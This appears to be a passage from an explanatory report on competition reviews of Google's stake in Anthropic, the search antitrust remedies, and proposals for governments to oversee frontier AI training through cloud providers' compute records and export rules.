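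The CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google held only non-voting shares, could convert its loans only into more non-voting shares, and had no board seat. It had consultation rights, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. The CMA found no sign in the companies' documents that Anthropic deferred to Google. Anthropic told the CMA that it does not set its strategy around its investors' separate business interests, and a spokesperson quoted by the East Anglian Daily Times called Anthropic "an independent company".

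It was harder to decide whether supplying compute gave Google material influence over Anthropic. In an earlier case about Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, the CMA had explained that a compute contract could give the supplier material influence over a developer that became dependent on it. The CMA decided that Anthropic had avoided depending on Google by using Amazon as its primary cloud provider, selling its models through several channels and raising money from a range of investors. None of Anthropic's agreements with Google required Google's consent for a particular course of action.

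Anthropic's UK turnover was also below £70 million. The CMA left the share-of-supply test undecided, because without material influence there was nothing to review.

### Do those reasons still hold?

Google and Anthropic have signed far larger contracts since then, and Anthropic has become a public company. These changes affect the CMA's reasons in different ways.

| CMA's reason in 2024 | Position in late 2026 | Does it still hold? |
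|---|---|---|
| Google has no votes or board seat | Google's new shares are also non-voting, and the founders and a trust elect the directors | Yes |
| Anthropic has several compute suppliers | It has more of them, but its largest minimum commitment is to Google | Partly |
| Anthropic has many sources of money | It raised $91.6 billion from the public in November | Yes, more strongly |
| Internal documents show no deference to Google | The documents date from 2024 or earlier | Unknown |
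| UK turnover is below £70 million | The threshold is now £100 million, but Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $17.0 billion in one quarter | Almost certainly not |

At the exchange rate the CMA used in 2024, £100 million is less than 1% of that quarter's revenue. The size of Anthropic's UK business would therefore probably no longer prevent the CMA from investigating, and a new inquiry would depend on whether Google has material influence over Anthropic.

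The strongest argument that Google has influence over Anthropic would start from compute. The CMA wrote in 2024 that having more than one supplier does not by itself rule out material influence. Anthropic is also committed to Google for years. But a long contract restricts Google too, because it can't threaten to withdraw capacity it has promised. Google's leverage would come from capacity that Anthropic needs but has not yet secured, particularly for the years after 2028.

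Google's financing gives it less leverage over Anthropic than it might have had. The CMA's guidance gives the example of a lender that threatens to withdraw a loan unless the borrower follows a certain policy. Google still has some conditional finance to offer, but Anthropic now holds many times that amount in cash. Google's lease guarantees may give it more leverage, because banks rely on them.

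The CMA could well reach the same conclusion, but it would need new evidence about how much Anthropic depends on Google. The published decision provides no baseline because the CMA redacted Google's stake and the percentage of Anthropic's compute that Google supplied. If the CMA treated Google's November share purchase as a new merger event, the four-month limit would expire in March 2027.

### The CMA's cloud market investigation

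In its separate investigation of cloud services, the CMA did find that competition was not working well. Fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. One reason is egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds. Another is that each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so customers who switch have to rework their software and retrain staff. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% too high, UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year, though this was an illustration, not an estimate of actual overcharging.

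The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended that its board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose rules on their conduct. Both had much larger market shares than Google and had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. The CMA thought that rules for these two would help most customers directly and put pressure on other providers.

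Some of the CMA's findings concerned harm to Google. Microsoft charged Google and Amazon more for some of its software than it charged certain customers on its own cloud, and the CMA found that this weakened both companies as competitors. Google could also point to its January 2024 announcement that customers leaving its cloud would no longer pay egress fees.

The CMA's findings do not clear Google's business with AI labs. The CMA called Google, Microsoft and Amazon strong suppliers of AI compute, but found that AI had not yet materially changed competition in cloud services as a whole. It also decided that minimum-spending agreements did not harm competition, because rivals could still compete profitably against them. That decision covers the general cloud market, and it is hard to know whether the CMA would decide the same about a commitment as large as Anthropic's, from a lab partly owned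 by its supplier.

The CMA's board did not follow the recommendation. It accepted voluntary steps from Amazon and Microsoft, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software*, published on 31 March 2026. The two companies agreed to drop egress fees for UK customers who switch, lower them for customers who use several clouds, and link their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The board chose to investigate Microsoft's business software instead. The law firm Macfarlanes questioned the decision to set aside a recommendation from the CMA's own independent inquiry group.

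Lower fees may not change much. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, say early reforms have had little effect and want lawmakers to address how large providers bundle their products. The CMA's review, due after six months, also found the voluntary steps insufficient. On 16 October the CMA said Amazon and Microsoft could do more about the remaining barriers, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, reported that the CMA had also proposed tougher rules for Microsoft's software. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for a final decision on that software.

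The European Commission has also focused on the two market leaders, Amazon and Microsoft. Retail Gazette's *EU targets Amazon and Microsoft cloud dominance in 'Big Tech' crackdown* (2026) reported the Commission's preliminary view in June that both companies' cloud services should be designated "gatekeepers", a status that brings extra duties under EU law. These measures could help Google by making it easier for Amazon and Microsoft customers to move to its cloud.

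### The search case and Google's Anthropic shares

The most direct threat to Google's stake came from an antitrust case about internet search. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a US federal judge, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. That November the Justice Department proposed remedies that included making Google sell its Chrome browser and give up stakes in AI companies whose products might compete with search. The department was concerned that Google could use such stakes to control the technology most likely to replace its search engine. Google replied that the proposals would discourage its investment in AI.

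Anthropic, which was not a defendant, objected in February 2025. It argued that a forced sale would lower Anthropic's value and make it harder to raise money, weakening a competitor to Google. In March the department dropped the demand, citing a risk of unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry, and asked instead that Google give notice of future AI investments.

Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025 and did not order Google to sell Chrome. The remedies bar Google from exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine, Chrome and the Gemini app, and require it to share some search data with competitors. They do not require Google to sell its Anthropic shares, and it was free to buy more in 2026.

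Anthropic's objection was more persuasive in 2025 than it would be now. Anthropic was then a private company that depended on a few large investors, whereas today Google could sell its Anthropic shares gradually on the stock market. A sale would remove Google's financial interest in Anthropic's success, but it would not change Anthropic's compute contracts or make Anthropic less dependent on Google for chips.

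## Could governments use Google Cloud to oversee AI development?

Some AI policy researchers think governments could use Google's position as a compute supplier to oversee AI development, though competition authorities have treated that position as a possible problem. A lab that trains a frontier model on rented chips can't hide the scale of its work from the chips' owner. Governments could therefore ask cloud providers to identify such customers, record how much compute they use and, in serious cases, end their access. Google could already do much of this for the machines it rents out. It is less suited to judging its competitors or itself, and current rules require far less of cloud providers than the researchers propose.

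### Why compute?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments could use compute to see who is building powerful AI, influence who gets the resources to do so, and enforce rules. Several of the paper's writers worked at OpenAI. AI development also needs data and algorithms, but people can copy those at almost no cost, while chips are physical objects. Suppliers can refuse to provide chips, regulators can count them and measure their speed, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Large data centres are also hard to hide.

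Oversight based on compute is limited because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better training methods produce the same ability with less compute, and a small model trained on biological data could be dangerous even if training it took little compute. A compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, therefore works best as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine directly.

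### The duties that researchers propose

A know-your-customer rule requires a business to verify its customers' identities. Banks have long followed such rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending them to companies that supply large amounts of AI compute. Providers would check customers above a threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the US government. Microsoft, itself a large cloud provider, had already suggested something similar.

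Egan and Heim also saw the scheme as an alternative to banning Chinese companies from American clouds. The US government can't take back an exported chip or control its use, but a cloud provider knows how much compute each customer is using and can stop the service at any time.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, went further and proposed four roles for providers:

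- **Securing:** protecting models and data centres from theft and attack.
- **Record keeping:** storing basic information about who used how much compute.
- **Verification:** checking customers' identities and whether their reports to regulators are accurate.
- **Enforcement:** restricting compute for customers that break the rules.

Governments already use private companies to enforce rules on their customers. Airlines, for example, must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board.

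Google already has commercial reasons to do the first two, since customers want security and Google needs records to bill them. Enforcement would be a bigger change. A lab that has reserved capacity under a long contract could sue if Google withdrew it, so Google would probably need the backing of a law or a government order.

### What Google can and cannot see

Heim and colleagues think providers could do much of this with data they already collect. The table applies their analysis to a customer renting TPUs in Google's data centres.

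| Information | Can Google normally see it? |
|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Yes, but false documents or a reseller can hide the real user |
| Payments | Yes |
| Chip-hours (number of chips multiplied by hours of use) | Yes |
| Location | Yes for the machines, less reliably for the people using them |
| Training or inference | Probably, from patterns in how the hardware is running |
| Training data and code | Not without access to the customer's content |
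| Purpose of the work | Only if the customer discloses it |
| The model's abilities | Not without testing the model |

Google's standard cloud terms distinguish customers' own data from account, billing and technical records. Google may process customers' data only on their instructions, unless the law requires otherwise, while it uses the records to run the service. An oversight scheme would fit these terms fairly well if it needed only those records, but not if it required Google to inspect training data. Large labs may also have negotiated stricter terms.

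Confidential computing, the kind of sealed hardware planned for Google's TPU 8tx, might reduce this problem. Heim and colleagues hope that customers could eventually use it to prove specific facts, such as that they had run a required safety test, without revealing anything else. This still needs research, and until it works, sealed hardware will mainly reduce what Google can see.

### Estimating a training run from a bill

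Several rules and proposals have used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. How long would a full pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips take to perform that many?

Each chip has a peak speed of 4.614 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, so the pod's peak is about 4.25 × 10¹⁹. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the run achieves 40% of the peak, the pod performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second and reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 68 days.

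Google's bill would show about 15 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim note that providers can convert chip-hours into total operations, but the bill alone wouldn't show that the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. If Google assumed peak speed throughout, it would calculate 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, two and a half times the true number, and conclude that the customer might have crossed the threshold after 27 days instead of 68.

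The customer's choice of precision adds to the uncertainty. Ironwood runs at half the speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the same 68 days at 40% of that lower peak would yield only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill would be the same in either case, and also if the customer had spent the time on hundreds of small experiments or on answering users' questions with a finished model.

A bill therefore gives an upper estimate of the training done on the machines it covers. Google can narrow this estimate by measuring how heavily the chips are used. But the lab may have done part of the training elsewhere, so the estimate is not an upper limit for the whole model.

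Frontier labs now pass these thresholds easily. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was for up to a million TPUs. If all of them were Ironwood chips training one model at 40% of peak, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 15 hours. Governments already know that Anthropic trains large models, so for well-known labs, a provider's records would be more useful for checking what the labs themselves report. Identity checks would be most useful when a large customer is unknown or using a false name.

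### The rules so far

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, proposed a know-your-customer rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It would not have required reports on American labs such as Anthropic or Meta. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the rule to domestic customers.

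Providers told the bureau that they collected different information from customers, though most required an email address and a payment method. Some commenters warned that skilled criminals would get around identity checks. Others expected foreign customers to switch to cloud companies outside the United States.

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* seems to have stalled. The AGORA database of AI laws lists it as proposed but not finalised, in an entry with text collected in March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the source of the AI reporting duty. The identity checks may have a better chance of returning because they come from an earlier order, which Trump signed in 2021.

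Executive Order 14110 also shows how much the details of a threshold matter. Its interim definition covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and were trained on a cluster in one data centre with a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. The Ironwood pod in the example has less than half that peak speed. A 100-day run on it would have used enough operations to meet the definition, but the cluster would have been too slow unless regulators counted neighbouring pods on the same network.

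The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and puts the duty on the developer. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which the same pod would reach in about a week. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Act does not require the cloud provider to report the training run, so the Commission has no routine second source for the developer's compute figure.

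US export controls increasingly address cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one abroad. The bureau began to narrow this gap in 2025. Under its guidance, as described in Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, suppliers might need a licence if they knew a cloud provider would use their chips to train models for Chinese companies. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made checks against unauthorised remote users a condition of certain chip-export licences.

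The broader change took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will supply a "significant volume" of compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Data centres that were already supplying such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

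The rule covers TPUs. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies to chips in export class 3A090 and computers in class 4A090. The official text of 3A090, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), names tensor processing units. It measures a chip by "total processing performance", roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For Ironwood that is 4,614 × 8 = 36,912, more than seven times the 4,800 threshold for the most tightly controlled group.

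Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" compute as a combined score of 12 million, which is about 325 Ironwood chips. At 40% of peak, those chips would need more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers customers much smaller than a frontier lab.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who must act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US know-your-customer proposal | A foreign customer opens an account or trains a large model | Cloud provider | Proposed in January 2024, apparently stalled |
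| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Developer | In force |
| US remote-access rule | More than 12 million in total processing performance for a company based in China or another listed country | Exporter, or the data centre's owner or operator | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The remote-access rule is the closest of the three to what Egan and Heim proposed, but it is meant to keep compute from foreign rivals. It does not require Google to report on the safety of any model. It also appears to exclude chips that stay in the United States, since it applies to exports and later transfers abroad.

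The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see. This exemption will be awkward to apply because a provider normally can't see what a customer's workload is for. Google would have to rely on the customer's word or inspect workloads more closely than its contracts usually allow.

### Google as an overseer of its rivals

Google competes with most of the labs it would monitor. A report that a rival had broken the rules could delay that rival's next model and help Gemini. Even honest monitoring would give Google a legal reason to collect information about competitors' training, the kind of information that worried the FTC's staff.

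Google also has a reason to be lenient with Anthropic, because cutting Anthropic off would cost Google revenue and reduce the value of its stake in the company. So Google might be too strict with one lab and too lenient with another, and outsiders would struggle to tell either from good judgement.

The simplest remedy is to give Google very little discretion. The law could set the reporting threshold and specify what each report must contain, and a government office could decide how to respond. Google's compliance staff could send the reports directly to that office without sharing them with Google DeepMind. Egan and Heim want the Commerce Department to build its own expertise to run such a scheme. That expertise would matter even more if the department would otherwise have to rely on Google's.

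Google's own training is harder to oversee because no separate cloud company bills for the work or sees it when Google DeepMind trains Gemini on Google's TPUs. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by calling its compute use internal, and Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies keep the same records for themselves as for customers. But those records would come from the company under scrutiny. An independent auditor could compare them with chip deliveries and electricity use, which are harder to falsify than an internal log. Without such a check, the rules would be stricter for labs that rent from Google than for Google itself.

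Labs also divide their work among suppliers, as Anthropic does. If a lab performs 6 × 10²⁵ operations on Google's chips and the same number on Amazon's, the model has passed the 10²⁶ reporting threshold, but neither provider has seen enough to report it. Splitting a single training run between two clouds is difficult because the chips must exchange results constantly. Doing the first stage of training on one cloud and later stages on another is much easier, and a lab may do so for ordinary commercial reasons.

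Egan and Heim recommend that providers cooperate to prevent evasion, and that the government explain what information they can share without breaking antitrust law. It would probably be safer for providers not to share information with one another. Labs could instead report the total compute behind each model to a regulator, which could compare those reports with separate records from Google, Amazon and other providers to catch errors in either. This would combine the European approach, in which the lab reports, with the American proposal, in which the cloud provider does.

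Google may see little of how customers use TPUs outside its own data centres. The November rule is a useful model for this case because it still applies after the chips are exported. If a data centre abroad begins supplying a Chinese company after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. A safety rule could likewise apply to whoever runs the machines. Governments would then have more companies to supervise, some with much less experience than Google.

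### Privacy and concentrated power

Cloud companies objected strongly to the 2024 proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure businesses, told the Commerce Department that the rule had "fatal flaws" and would harm users who value the privacy of sensitive personal and commercial information. This objection is strongest against checks on every foreign account, since most cloud customers have nothing to do with frontier AI. It is weaker against a rule limited to customers who spend tens of millions of dollars or more on compute, because there are few of them and nearly all are companies.

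Even for those customers, records of chip use can be commercially sensitive. A sudden rise in use might reveal that a lab is about to finish a new model. Any office that collected such records from every provider would also be an attractive target for spies.

Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls on compute could concentrate power. A government able to cut off any lab's access to chips could do so for political reasons, and the lab might fail before a court heard its case. Limiting cut-offs to serious breaches and requiring a published reason and a quick appeal would reduce the danger. Those protections depend on courts and officials respecting them, so the risk would vary widely between countries.

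Oversight through the cloud can also conflict with competition policy, because it is easiest when a few large companies own most of the compute, and competition authorities worry about that concentration. Heim and colleagues expect their proposals to have little effect on competition because the proposals would apply only to very large providers and workloads. That seems reasonable for record keeping but less certain for enforcement, since a smaller provider might lose customers if labs thought Google had more influence with the regulator.
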